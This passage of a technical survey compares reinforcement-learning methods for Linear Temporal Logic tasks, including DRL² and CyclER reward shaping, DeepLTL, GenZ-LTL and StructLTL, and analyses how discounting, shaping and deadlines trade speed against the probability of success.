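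They tested the idea on planning programs, which know the environment but can look only a limited number of steps ahead. In one task, a student had to pass every course in an order that respected the prerequisites. With four years of four courses each, none of the five planners succeeded in any of 30 trials without shaping, and all five succeeded in all 30 with it. In a second task, the planners had to contain a wildfire. The four stronger planners ran out of memory without shaping. With it, they scored between 617 and 637, compared with 263 for doing nothing.

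Camacho and colleagues also propose shrinking the potentials as time passes, to encourage early success. Their runs have a fixed length, and to keep the best policy unchanged they subtract whatever potential the agent still holds at the end. Early and late successes therefore receive the same total from shaping, with or without the shrinking, though the shrinking can still steer a short-sighted search towards early progress.

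### DRL²: values for the automaton itself

Bagatella and colleagues calculate potentials instead of counting steps. Their method, DRL² (Directed Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic), treats the automaton as a small random process with its own rewards.

Take a simplified automaton for the farming robot. In state 0 the robot still has to visit field a, in state 1 it has visited a and needs c, state 2 is accepting, and state 3 is the dead end it enters by going into field b. From states 0 and 1, the automaton can stay, advance or fall into the dead end. From state 2, it returns to state 0 or falls into the dead end. DRL² then works as follows:

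1. It assigns a probability to each move the automaton allows, starting from the optimistic assumption that all of them are equally likely at every step. Formally, this is a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. It works like α imaginary observations divided evenly among the allowed moves.
2. It computes the value of each automaton state under eventual discounting. If K is the table of probabilities, R the list of rewards and D the table with the discount factors on its diagonal, the values V satisfy V = R + DKV, so V = (I − DK)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
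3. It averages these values over several tables drawn from the distribution and uses the result as the potential.
4. It adds γ(b′)V(b′) − V(b) to the agent's reward when the automaton moves from b to b′. Here γ(b′) is γ if b′ is accepting and 1 otherwise.
5. It counts the automaton moves that the agent actually makes, adds them to the imaginary ones and recomputes the values, in the experiments every 2,000 steps.

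With γ = 0.99 and equal probabilities, states 0, 1 and 2 have values of about 0.285, 0.571 and 1.141, and the dead end has value 0. Reaching field a gives an immediate reward of 0.285, going on to field c gives another 0.559, and entering field b from state 1 gives −0.571. When there is a dead end, the matrix in the published formula has no inverse, because the dead end's equation is V = V, which any value satisfies. Xuan and colleagues analysed this ambiguity. The program must first set the dead end's value to 0, then solve for the other values.

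The imaginary observations are essential at the start, when shaping is most useful. If the program used only the agent's real moves, every value would be 0 until the first accepting visit, and the shaping would not help the agent before then.

A formula such as "visit a, then b, then c" creates another problem, because its automaton has no dead end. Every state eventually leads to acceptance, and delay doesn't lower a state's value, just as under eventual discounting, so all the values equal 1/(1 − γ). Bagatella and colleagues add an imaginary dead end that the automaton can enter from any state, which works like a discount on each automaton step. They acknowledge that this can make the agent impatient, but the effect fades as real observations accumulate. Suppose α is 1,000 and a state has three allowed moves: stay, advance and fall into the imaginary dead end. At first the state's value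 is half that of the next state, and after the agent has advanced 3,000 times it is about 91% of the next state's value.

The program learns from the data how often the agent fails, but not how long the agent takes. Suppose the automaton stays in state 1 on 98% of steps and advances or fails on 1% each. Then V₁ = 0.98V₁ + 0.01V₂, so V₁ is still half of V₂, as it was when all three outcomes had probability 1/3.

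### What the DRL² experiments show

Bagatella and colleagues first used Q-learning on small grids, with ten random seeds per experiment. Depending on the task, the agent had to stay in a corridor until it reached a goal 7, 9 or 11 steps away, visit several zones in order, or circle through two to four zones repeatedly while avoiding the centre. The baselines were Q-learning alone, counterfactual experience replay, and a potential that favoured automaton states the agent had rarely visited.

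DRL² had the clearest advantage on the harder versions, where random movement seldom reached an accepting state. When the researchers moved the zones closer to the start, experience replay did equally well. Without the imaginary dead end, DRL² did no better than plain Q-learning on the tasks with zones in a fixed order.

However, these grid experiments did not use eventual discounting for learning, so they show how shaping helps an agent that already has a reason to hurry. In an appendix, the researchers explain that applying eventual discounting strictly "results in a largely uniform policy", because in most states no action lowers the chance of success. Evaluating such an agent would have taken too many steps. They give no measurements, but this is direct evidence that the flat values described in the previous section affect real learners.

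The robot experiments did use eventual discounting, with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous actions. A simulated arm had to stretch out without moving sideways, or line up three cubes. A four-legged robot with 12 controllable joints had to walk down a narrow corridor or through two zones, and a two-legged one had to reach four positions in order or do front flips forever. The results were noisier than on the grids, and experience replay was less effective. DRL² was competitive on the easier tasks and tended to do better on the harder ones. The researchers suggest that replay can create combinations of robot and automaton states that never occur, which may mislead a neural network.

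DRL² gives no guidance between automaton moves. If the robot never stumbles into field a, it never receives the first bonus.

### CyclER: a reward for each new step of a lap

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* introduces cycle experience replay, or CyclER. Before training, CyclER lists every path through the automaton from the start to an accepting state, and every path from one accepting visit to the next, leaving out paths with needless loops. It then gives the agent a reward of 1/n for each new transition along a path of n transitions. A repeated transition earns no reward until the agent next visits an accepting state.

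Suppose the agent has to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region and avoid a blue one. It has visited red and then green when the episode ends. The automaton has three paths to acceptance:

| Path | Reward for this run |
|---|---|
| All three regions at once | 0 |
| Red, then green and yellow together | 1/2 |
| Red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |

CyclER assigns rewards afterwards, using the path that gives the highest total, so the agent receives 2/3. This avoids rewarding progress along paths that are impossible in the environment, such as one that requires being in two separate regions at once. If the designer can measure how close the agent is to each region, a second version rewards getting closer to the next region, which guides the agent between automaton moves.

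*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, distinguishes shaping, which adds a term to an existing reward, from methods that replace the reward. By that test CyclER is a replacement, so it is not potential-based shaping and the 1999 theorem does not cover it. CyclER's own proof requires that there is a step M after which no failing run makes another accepting visit, whatever the policy. If M is 10, γ must be at least about 0.9991 to keep the error in the estimated satisfaction probability below 1%.

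The main experiments trained agents with PPO on three continuous tasks that also gave a reward unrelated to the formula. The table shows the average number of accepting visits per run.

| Method | Coloured regions | Robot visiting four zones | Robot pressing two buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Experience replay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Experience replay, formula only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

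In the two robot tasks, CyclER used the version that measures distance, which gave it an advantage over experience replay. But two other methods that also used distance never reached an accepting state in either task. They score a whole run against the formula, and that score is almost the same whether the run completes one lap or two. In a simpler test with two regions to visit, one to avoid and no second reward, experience replay also succeeded consistently, but CyclER learned faster and earned more reward.

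The visit counts favor faster agents because every run has a fixed length. Over an infinite run, each completed lap gives a total reward of 1 before discounting, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand.

### Gradients from a differentiable simulator

Another approach is to make the reward smooth. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses simulators that can calculate how a small change in an action would change everything that follows. An ordinary LTL reward makes no use of this information, because a robot is either in the field or not. The paper's method replaces each true-or-false label with a probability that rises smoothly as the robot crosses the boundary into the field. The automaton then has a probability of being in each state, and the reward is proportional to the probability of the accepting states.

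In their example, a car travelling at 10 m/s must stop in a parking area between 10 and 20 metres ahead without entering the grass beyond it. The constant decelerations that succeed are those between 2.5 and 5 m/s². With ordinary labels, the return changes abruptly at those two values. Soft labels make these changes gradual, so the simulator can give the learner the direction in which the return increases.

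The experiments used four simulated robots, with five random seeds each. For a pole on a cart, both algorithms that used the gradients scored above 0.8 out of 1 within 20 million steps, while soft actor-critic failed with every seed even after 100 million. On a one-legged robot, the gradient methods again passed 0.8 within 20 million steps, while PPO needed all 100 million to converge. The same two gradient methods did much worse with ordinary labels, so simulator gradients alone were not enough.

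The scores are returns, which only approximate satisfaction probabilities. Soft labels can make the approximation poor for an "eventually" goal. Suppose a robot with the task F a (eventually be inside the field) hovers just outside the field, where the soft label gives it a 1% chance of being inside. At each step, 1% of the remaining probability moves to the automaton's accepting state and stays there. After 500 steps, that state holds more than 99% of the probability. If the discount factor is 0.99 at accepting states and 0.99999 elsewhere, hovering forever has a soft return above 0.999, but its exact return is 0 because the robot never enters the field.

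The paper's theorem limits the gap to 0.5 in this case, so it cannot be correct as stated. Its proof overlooks that the automaton remembers earlier errors. The researchers do note that the label probabilities must be exactly 0 or 1 beyond some threshold. A designer could enforce this with a label that is exactly 0 outside the field, or at least outside a narrow margin around it.

The method also discounts non-accepting steps slightly, so the agent weakly prefers speed, but this preference comes from the discount and not from the soft labels.

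### Fast and slow runs still tie

The effect of potentials on delay is easiest to see by adding them up. As before, let Γₜ be the eventual discount at step t, which multiplies γ once for every earlier accepting visit, and let bₜ be the automaton's state. If the extra reward at each step is γ(bₜ)Φ(bₜ₊₁) − Φ(bₜ), the potentials in between cancel and the first T steps add

Γ_T Φ(b_T) − Φ(b₀).

A run that satisfies the formula makes infinitely many accepting visits, so Γ_T tends to 0 and shaping adds −Φ(b₀) in total, however long those visits take to reach. With γ = 0.99 and an initial potential of 0.2, the road and the detour at the fork are both worth 99.8 instead of 100. Going at once and waiting first also still have equal value, because a wait leaves the automaton in the same state and earns no extra reward.

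The formulas published for DRL² do not cancel quite like this. The definition of the return leaves the current state out of Γₜ, as above, but the extra reward uses the discount of the new state, γ(b′), instead of the old one. The proof switches without comment to a Γₜ that includes the current state, which makes the terms cancel again. If a program combines the two published definitions, a successful run of the farming robot receives −1.14 from shaping instead of −0.29. This amount is small compared with a return of 100. It is also the same for fast and slow runs, so they still tie. Using the old state's discount in the extra reward fixes the mismatch.

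Agents trained with shaping may still get faster. On the tasks with zones in a fixed order, Bagatella and colleagues found that DRL² agents succeeded from the earliest episodes and then reached the accepting state sooner and sooner. But those agents were not trained with eventual discounting, and their episodes lasted only 70 steps.

Other designs add a separate penalty for time. *RLAF* (2025) includes a baseline that combines automaton potentials with a penalty of 0.1 per step and a reward of 10 for success. Without discounting, the road would earn about 9 and the detour about 0, and the step penalty accounts for the whole difference. Such a penalty is dangerous under eventual discounting, because a run that stops making accepting visits incurs it at every later step with no further discounting, so its return falls without limit.

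### When stopping near the goal pays

If a run makes no accepting visits, Γ_T stays at 1, so the potential of its final state does not cancel and the agent keeps it.

Let γ be 0.9, so that success is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 before shaping. The potential is 0.2 at the start, 0.8 near the goal and 0 in the dead end. An agent near the goal can stop there forever or continue, which succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to the dead end. Measured from the start, the two policies are worth:

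- Stopping: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- Continuing: 10p − 0.2.

With shaping, stopping is better than continuing if p is below 0.08. Without shaping, stopping is worth 0 and continuing is worth 10p, so the agent should continue whenever it has any chance of success. When p is above 0 but below 0.08, shaping therefore changes the best policy from continuing to stopping, which is certain to fail.

This does not contradict the consistency result for DRL², which covers only policies whose eventual discount tends to 0. Such policies satisfy the formula with probability 1, so they already have the highest possible return. The agent that stops does not meet this condition, nor does the one that continues, because it sometimes fails. Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail in random environments with a dead end, but say it holds for the best policies in the tasks they tested.

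The size of the potentials matters. When the dead end has potential 0, stopping is better than continuing if p is below (1 − γ) times the potential near the goal. For state 1 of the farming robot, with a potential of 0.571 and γ = 0.99, that threshold is about 0.6%. In the robot experiments, the researchers multiplied the extra reward by 10, which would raise the threshold to 5.7%. More accurate potentials would not solve the problem either, because stopping and continuing would be equally good if the potential near the goal were its true value, 10p in the example above.

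CyclER has a milder version of this fault. The agent keeps its rewards for partial progress even if it later fails, so it has no reason to stop early. But with γ = 0.99, a route that is certain to complete two of three transitions and then fail earns 2/3, which is more than a direct route earns if its probability of success is below about 0.7%.

When training runs have a fixed length, the designer can subtract the remaining potential at the end, as Camacho and colleagues do. In the example, stopping would then be worth −0.2 and continuing 10p − 0.2, so continuing would always be better. An infinite run has no last step at which to do this. A discount slightly below 1 on non-accepting steps, used in the shaping term as well, would have the same effect, because an idle agent's potential would gradually lose its value. But with this discount, every delay would again lower the agent's return.

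## Discounting every step, and planning beyond the next subtask

Neither eventual discounting nor potential-based shaping gives an agent a reason to hurry. In DeepLTL, Jackermeier and Abate provide one by discounting every step again. They also address subtask myopia, a second cause of slow behaviour that no choice of discount factor removes.

### An objective that rewards speed

DeepLTL trains a single agent to carry out any formula a user gives it, including formulas not seen in training. The objective is the ordinary discounted return, with a reward of 1 at every step in an accepting state, averaged over formulas as well as random runs. The threshold that γ must exceed to prevent impatience therefore applies here too.

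Jackermeier and Abate justify this objective by arguing that people in practice often prefer a faster policy even if it succeeds slightly less often. They call the problem "efficient LTL satisfaction" and acknowledge that its solutions may not maximize the probability of satisfying the specification.

They set γ to 0.94 in a grid world and to 0.998 for a simulated robot. With these settings, the three routes to field a have the following values, again multiplied by 1 − γ:

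| γ | Road | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.539 | 0.795 | 0.002 |
| 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.896 | 0.819 |

At γ = 0.94 the agent takes the shortcut, which saves eight steps but fails one time in ten. At γ = 0.998 it takes the road. If the road were closed, it would choose the shortcut over the detour, even if the shortcut succeeded only 83% of the time.

The main problem with this objective is that γ determines how much of its chance of success the agent will trade for speed, and the designer never states that trade-off. At γ = 0.94, the agent will give up as much as 6% of its chance of success to save one step, and 46% to save ten. At γ = 0.998, the figures are 0.2% and 2%. The two settings are closer than they look, because the robot's tasks take far more steps. A typical task took DeepLTL about 10 steps on the grid and up to 300 with the robot, and in both cases the discount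 over the whole task is about 0.54. Under the stated objective, either agent would therefore accept a failure risk of about 45% if it could finish immediately.

A designer might be happy with that exchange but didn't choose it. The paper lists γ among the settings of the learning algorithm, next to the batch size and the learning rate. The terms of the exchange also depend on how long a step lasts. If a programmer halves the simulator's time step and leaves γ alone, every trip takes twice as many steps and the agent becomes more willing to take risks.

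In training, DeepLTL gives the agent a reward of 1 for completing its task and −1 for entering a region it has to avoid. Suppose that when the shortcut fails, it leads into such a region after two steps. The shortcut is then worth (0.9 − 0.1)γ², which is 0.707 at γ = 0.94 and 0.797 at γ = 0.998. The agent with γ = 0.94 still prefers the shortcut to the road, but the agent with γ = 0.998 would now take the detour over the shortcut if the road were closed. A penalty of −2 would lower the shortcut's value further.

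Jackermeier and Abate did not measure how much satisfaction probability their agents gave up. They describe a version that uses eventual discounting and also gives the policy a flag for each step of its task that leads to an accepting state, but they leave testing it to future work. We therefore cannot tell from the published results whether a DeepLTL agent failed because it accepted a lower chance of satisfying the task or because it learned imperfectly.

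### Why a discount cannot cure subtask myopia

Suppose a robot has to reach a blue region and then a green one, which in LTL is F (blue ∧ F green). One blue region is 5 steps from the robot and 40 steps from green. Another is 8 steps from the robot and 6 from green. Going through the first takes 45 steps in all, and going through the second takes 14.

Many methods for following arbitrary formulas split the task into subtasks and train a policy to complete each one. The policy for "reach blue" receives its reward on entering a blue region, so the near region is worth γ⁵ and the far one γ⁸. The near region is worth more for every γ between 0 and 1, and the two tie at γ = 1, so raising γ can't make the far region the better choice. Discounting encourages speed only up to the point where the reward arrives. If the reward came only when the robot reached green, the far region would be worth more,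 since γ¹⁴ is greater than γ⁴⁵.

With the reward moved to the end of the task, the policy still needs to know what follows the current subtask. If its input includes only the current subtask, the robot has to behave the same on the way to blue whether green or yellow comes next, although the best blue region may differ between the two cases.

### Earlier agents for arbitrary formulas

In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) gave the policy the whole formula. After each step, their program rewrites the formula to describe only what remains to be done. For example, F (a ∧ F c) becomes F c once the robot has visited field a. A neural network then processes the structure of the remaining formula, operator by operator. They tested the method on sets of up to about 10³⁹ different tasks.

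An agent of this kind can in principle plan ahead, but it has to learn what the operators mean. Vaezipoor and colleagues therefore first train the network on LTL tasks that do not depend on the final environment. The method also works only for formulas that a finite run can prove true or false. GF a, for example, never reduces to "true", however often the robot visits field a, so the agent never learns that it has succeeded.

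*Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) keeps a separate policy for each proposition but also gives each policy the list of later propositions. Training starts with single subtasks and moves to longer sequences once the agent succeeds often enough. At each length, the program generates several random sequences and trains on the one with the lowest estimated value, which concentrates practice on what the agent does worst. According to Jackermeier and Abate, the method doesn't support tasks joined by "and" or tasks that go on forever.

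GCRL-LTL, which Wenjie Qiu, Wensen Mao and He Zhu introduced in 2023, was the first of these methods to handle endless tasks. It trains a policy to reach each proposition, uses the learned values to search the Büchi automaton for a good path, then completes the subtasks on that path one by one. The search covers the whole task, but the policy that moves the robot receives only the current subtask. The search also ignores which regions to avoid, and the method accounts for them only while following the path.

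### Reach-avoid sequences

DeepLTL keeps the automaton but gives the policy a complete path through it.

1. A search lists the paths from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state.
2. The program turns each path into a reach-avoid sequence. Each element names the labels that would move the automaton along the path and the labels that would take it elsewhere. For ¬b U (a ∧ F c), the sequence is "reach a, avoid b" and then "reach c, avoid nothing".
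3. A neural network condenses the sequence into a fixed number of values. It reads the sequence backwards, because the earliest elements matter most for the next action. If the path ends in a cycle that repeats forever, the program includes only a few repetitions.
4. In training, the agent practises on random sequences, which become longer and harder as it improves. The reward of 1 comes only when it completes the whole sequence.
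5. In use, the learned value function estimates the return of every available sequence. The agent follows the best one and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

The formula (FG a) ∨ F b, where ∨ means "or", illustrates the last step. One sequence is to reach field b, and the other is to jump to the accepting part of the automaton and then stay in field a forever. A robot that starts beside field b will normally prefer the first, while one that can reach b only through a dangerous area may prefer the second.

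In the task with two blue regions, the reward now comes at green, and the policy's input includes green while the robot is still heading for blue. A well-trained robot will therefore go to the far blue region. The list of things to avoid leaves out departures from the chosen path that lower the estimated return by less than 0.4, because Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every departure restricted the agent too much.

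DeepLTL has to construct the automaton, which is too large to build for some formulas. This was not a problem in the paper's largest example, where the automaton had 656 states and the agent succeeded 98% of the time.

### Faster and more reliable than its predecessors

Jackermeier and Abate trained DeepLTL, GCRL-LTL and LTL2Action for 15 million steps in each of three environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with randomly placed letters. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot drives between coloured zones, and in FlatWorld, an agent moves across a plane with overlapping coloured regions. The table lists success rates and average steps for five of their sixteen formulas, over five training runs with 500 episodes each.

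| Task | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: a, then c without touching b; also d | 75%, 29.48 steps | 94%, 15.29 | 100%, 9.66 |
| Grid: h, then i; touching a, b, c or d before h adds three more letters | 44%, 31.84 | 100%, 25.63 | 100%, 9.48 |
| Robot: green, then yellow without touching blue; also magenta | 60%, 424 | 85%, 452 | 92%, 303 |
| Robot: blue or magenta, then yellow, never touching green on the way | 66%, 293 | 85%, 291 | 91%, 187 |
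| Plane: yellow, or a green-blue overlap and then orange; touching blue first adds magenta | 56%, 48.85 | 64%, 17.76 | 100%, 37.04 |

Step counts cover only successful runs, so a method can look fast because it fails on the difficult layouts. That may explain the last row, where GCRL-LTL needed half as many steps as DeepLTL but failed more than a third of the time. Both methods always succeeded in the second row, so the comparison there avoids this problem, and DeepLTL needed less than half as many steps as GCRL-LTL.

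These results are weak evidence about whether discounting every step is a good idea. All three methods used the same discount factor in each environment, so DeepLTL's extra speed must come from how it represents and chooses tasks. RAD-embeddings, a 2024 method, gives the policy a summary of the whole automaton. On the robot task in the third row, it succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as DeepLTL, but took 470 steps on average, so access to the full task evidently does not guarantee an efficient route.

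To test planning around safety rules, Jackermeier and Abate arranged the robot's zones so that the choice of target mattered. The robot had to reach green or yellow without first touching blue, and visit magenta at some point. Yellow was the safer target. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of episodes, LTL2Action in 50.2% and GCRL-LTL in 9.2%. GCRL-LTL typically chose green without accounting for the blue zone. They designed this single layout to expose that weakness, so the size of the gap is not typical. In their main robot tasks, GCRL-LTL succeeded at least 85% of the time.

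DeepLTL also worked on sequences longer than those in its training, which had a maximum length of three. On grid tasks with twelve letters to visit in order, it succeeded 98% of the time in 43 steps, compared with 93% in 60 steps for GCRL-LTL. When the task was to reach six letters and avoid a different one on the way to each, DeepLTL succeeded 95% of the time, GCRL-LTL 62% and LTL2Action 13%.

### The case for one subtask at a time

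Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, argue that the policy is better off not seeing the rest of the subtask sequence. Their method, GenZ-LTL, extracts reach-avoid subtasks from the automaton much as DeepLTL does, but gives the policy only the current one. They call the method "myopic" and give three reasons for accepting that.

The first is that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. No training programme can cover them all, so a policy that reads whole sequences will meet unfamiliar ones. The second is that the robot may not be able to see the later targets yet, and knowing about them is then of little use. When Guo and colleagues hid half of the environment from the agent, GenZ-LTL outperformed DeepLTL in both success and safety.

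The third reason is that a single subtask allows a much simpler input. A robot that must reach blue and avoid green and yellow does not need to distinguish green from yellow. GenZ-LTL therefore merges the sensor readings into two channels, one for the target and one for everything to avoid. For distance sensors, the second channel holds the distance to the nearest forbidden zone in each direction. A policy trained this way can handle a colour that was absent from its training if the sensors measure it in the same way as the others.

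GenZ-LTL also treats forbidden regions differently from DeepLTL, which subtracts 1 for entering one, so a large enough gain in speed can outweigh the risk. GenZ-LTL trains a second value function to estimate the worst violation ahead and constrains the policy with that estimate. In principle this limits how much safety the policy can trade for speed within each subtask, although the discount still rewards reaching the target sooner.

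GenZ-LTL has a timeout rule for subtasks that turn out to be impossible. Suppose the task allows the agent to reach either magenta or a place where blue and green overlap, but the blue and green zones don't touch. If the agent chooses the overlap, it can search forever. GenZ-LTL sets a limit equal to the largest number of steps that any subtask needed once training had converged, plus a margin. When a subtask exceeds this limit, the agent abandons it and tries the best remaining alternative. In the experiments, DeepLTL, which has no such rule, often got stuck.

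Like an episode limit, the timeout acts as a hidden deadline. It stops the agent from pursuing an unreachable target forever, but it can also make it abandon a target that is merely far away, and the program does not return to an abandoned subtask during the run. If no alternatives remain, the program reports failure. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the task may still have been possible, because completing subtasks greedily can miss a solution.

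They compared the methods on sixteen formulas, half of them from the DeepLTL paper and half longer or with stricter safety rules. The averages for each group of four were:

| Tasks | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, original | 98%, 7.22 steps | 87%, 7.51 |
| Grid, harder | 95%, 9.82 | 76%, 10.62 |
| Robot, original | 99%, 254.69 | 91%, 220.39 |
| Robot, harder | 98%, 408.71 | 87%, 505.17 |

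GenZ-LTL succeeded more often in every group. Planning ahead should help with speed, and DeepLTL was about 13% faster on the original robot tasks. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which it had probably practised the sequences behind those formulas. On the harder robot tasks, GenZ-LTL needed 19% fewer steps than DeepLTL. When the researchers replaced the simple robot with a four-legged one, GenZ-LTL still succeeded about 94% of the time, while DeepLTL succeeded 9% of the time on the original tasks and never on the harder ones.

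The grid figures depend partly on how the agents chose their actions. On the first grid formula, DeepLTL's success rate is 100% in its own paper but 87% in Guo and colleagues' evaluation. The original evaluation sampled actions from the policy's learned probabilities, while Guo and colleagues removed the randomness. They found that restoring it raised DeepLTL's success rate but also its rate of safety violations.

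Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026) reached similar results in a larger comparison, *SpecRLBench*, which tested five methods on formulas like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. With the simulated robot, DeepLTL's success rate fell from 84% to 71% on the unfamiliar formulas, while GenZ-LTL's fell only from 98% to 96%. The same group also calculated the shortest possible routes on the grid and found that every method took longer than necessary on tasks with regions to avoid.

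### Tasks that punish a wrong first step

Most of these tests penalise subtask myopia only lightly, because a robot that visits the wrong blue zone can still drive to green. In *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) ran tests in which a robot that visits the wrong zone can no longer reach the next one. They rebuilt six methods in one software framework, so that differences in code outside the methods could not explain the results, and trained each method ten times.

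In the simplest test, the agent chooses between two one-way conveyor belts at the first step and can never leave the belt it has chosen. It must reach several targets in order. Both belts pass every target except the last, which is at the end of only one belt. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded 50% of the time, as often as an agent that always takes the same belt. GCRL-LTL's planner chooses a complete sequence, but its policy receives only the first target, which it can reach by either belt. The methods that give the policy the whole task generally kept high success rates even when the sequence had 32 targets.

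No value of γ could help the two failing methods. If the first target is equally far away on both belts, the belts tie at any discount, and the policy's input lacks the information that would break the tie.

The second test used a version of the robot environment in which entering a purple zone removes all the green ones for the rest of the episode. A robot that will need a green zone later must therefore avoid purple ones now. The table compares the results with those from the ordinary environment, which used different tasks.

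| Method | What the policy receives | Ordinary zones | Purple removes green |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | Whole sequence | 95% | 92.7% |
| DeepLTL | Whole sequence | 92% | 83.6% |
| GenZ-LTL | Current subtask | 100% | 70.0% |
| SemLTL | Whole task | 83% | 67.5% |
| GCRL-LTL | Current subtask | 93% | 66.9% |
| LTL2Action | Whole formula | 43% | 44.2% |

The ranking of DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL reverses. SemLTL, another 2026 method, did no better than GenZ-LTL, even though SemLTL's policy receives the whole task. Jackermeier and colleagues conclude that giving the policy the whole task is not enough, because it still has to learn to use that information.

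*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces StructLTL, the successor to DeepLTL. StructLTL replaces DeepLTL's lists of labels with short logical formulas. If four labels would advance the automaton and all of them have a true and c false, the policy receives "a and not c". This lets the policy combine what it has learned about separate propositions. StructLTL also lets the network weigh each later subtask by its relevance to the current one, so that a lock or a disappearing zone further along can influence the next action.

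Planning ahead becomes harder as the number of propositions grows. With a simulated robot arm and eight coloured targets, GenZ-LTL succeeded 100% of the time, StructLTL 94% and DeepLTL 51%. As Jackermeier and colleagues added colours, every method except GenZ-LTL got worse, and StructLTL's success rate dropped sharply beyond nine colours.

Most of GenZ-LTL's advantage on the arm comes from its merged sensor channels. Without them, its success rate with eight colours was 45%, below DeepLTL's. In a warehouse task where the robot also carries objects, the merging does not apply, and GenZ-LTL succeeded 84% of the time compared with 96% for StructLTL. So the evidence is stronger for simplifying the input than for ignoring later subtasks.

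This simplification makes planning ahead impossible. While the robot heads for blue, the merged channels contain no information about where green is, so even a policy that knew green came next could not choose the convenient blue zone. A third channel for the next target might restore some of that ability, but the published method has no such channel. Jackermeier and colleagues found no method that plans ahead, handles many propositions and needs no environment-specific sensor processing.

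*SpecMAGIC* (2026) extends the approach to teams of agents. A central planner searches over reach-avoid subtasks, and each agent follows a policy that takes that agent's subtask as input. The probability that the planner finds a valid plan is guaranteed to approach 1 as its search continues, but the planner may become a bottleneck as teams grow. The conveyor test shows that each subtask must specify how to reach the target as well as which target to reach. Otherwise, an agent can take the wrong belt even when the planner has chosen the right sequence.

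## Writing time into the specification

A discount factor penalizes delay, but it appears only among the settings of the learning algorithm. A designer who cares about speed can instead write that preference into the specification, where other people can read it and object to it. The specification can set a fixed or random deadline, or give each run a score that falls as the wait grows. Most of these specifications also make learning guarantees possible, because what happens after a very long time hardly affects the result.

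### Fixed deadlines

Suppose the robot at the fork has to reach field a within k steps. The value of each route is then the probability that it gets the robot there in time.

| Deadline | Road | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 steps | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

With a deadline of 5 steps, the robot takes the shortcut, which is the right choice if a late arrival is worthless. With 10 steps it takes the road. With 100 steps the road and the detour tie, because all arrivals within the deadline count the same. Arriving even one step late counts the same as never arriving.

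A deadline stops the robot from waiting forever. With k = 100, the robot can wait at the fork for 90 steps and still be certain to arrive on time by the road. At that point, leaving at once is worth 1 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9, because only the shortcut would then be fast enough. A greedy robot with correct values will therefore leave by then. If the road sometimes delayed the robot, leaving earlier would be strictly better. But once the deadline has passed, every policy is worth 0, so the robot has no reason to finish the trip.

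To behave this way, the robot needs to track how much time is left, so the automaton has to count. The automaton for F a has two states. For "a within k steps" it needs k + 1 waiting states, plus one for success and one for failure, or 103 states for k = 100. The product process can have that many copies of each environment state. Other timing requirements need many more states. If c must hold exactly 10 steps after every a, the automaton has to record at which of the last 10 steps a held, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities.

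The formulas also grow, since each extra step needs another X, although Yang and colleagues point out that specialised languages can state such requirements briefly. Another option is to end the run at a fixed step and use a version of LTL for finite runs. According to *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, the drawback is that GF a and FG a then both mean that a holds at the last step.

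A designer may want to bound the wait without knowing what number to choose. The "prompt" version of "eventually" requires a single bound that covers every wait but leaves its value open. For GF a, this excludes a robot whose absences grow without limit. It does not help choose between the routes at the fork, because the road meets a bound of 10, the detour meets a bound of 100, and even a route of ten million steps would meet some bound.

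In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) object to deadlines and prompt operators because both divide the future into a few zones, whereas the difference between near and far is gradual.

### A deadline that arrives at random

In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed, each "eventually", "always" and "until" has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. "Eventually a" succeeds if the robot reaches field a before the operator expires. If the chance of expiring is 1% per step, the probability of success is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 for the road, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366 for the detour and 0.9 × 0.99² ≈ 0.882 for the shortcut.

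These are the same values that ordinary discounting gives at γ = 0.99, because the operator is still active after N steps with probability γᴺ. The operator's expiry is the same random deadline that Chatterjee and colleagues found in discounted rewards, so geometric LTL is as impatient as ordinary discounting for F a.

The designer can interpret γ as the probability that an operator survives each step. The operator then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 20 for γ = 0.95. If the robot's mission really has a 5% chance of being cancelled at each step, the robot is right to take the shortcut, because that route is most likely to succeed. If nothing can cancel the mission, a robot that takes the shortcut accepts a 10% risk to avoid a cancellation that can't happen.

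A random deadline also needs no counter, because the chance of expiring at the next step is the same however long the operator has lasted. Littman and colleagues note that the extra states represent events, not the passage of time. In their example, a robot on a grid of 25 cells has to reach a red cell without touching a blue one, then go to a green cell. The best policy takes the robot around a blue wall to red, then straight through the wall to green, because blue is banned only until the robot reaches red. The environment and the specification together have 98 states, and a fixed deadline of 50 steps could multiply that number by about 50.

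They also argue that ordinary rewards cannot express some tasks. In their example, an agent has to reach a goal without touching a bad state, and it can choose between two actions. The first always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The second traps the agent in a bad state forever with probability p, and otherwise reaches the goal without touching a bad state. Only the second action can succeed, so the agent should take it whenever p is below 1.

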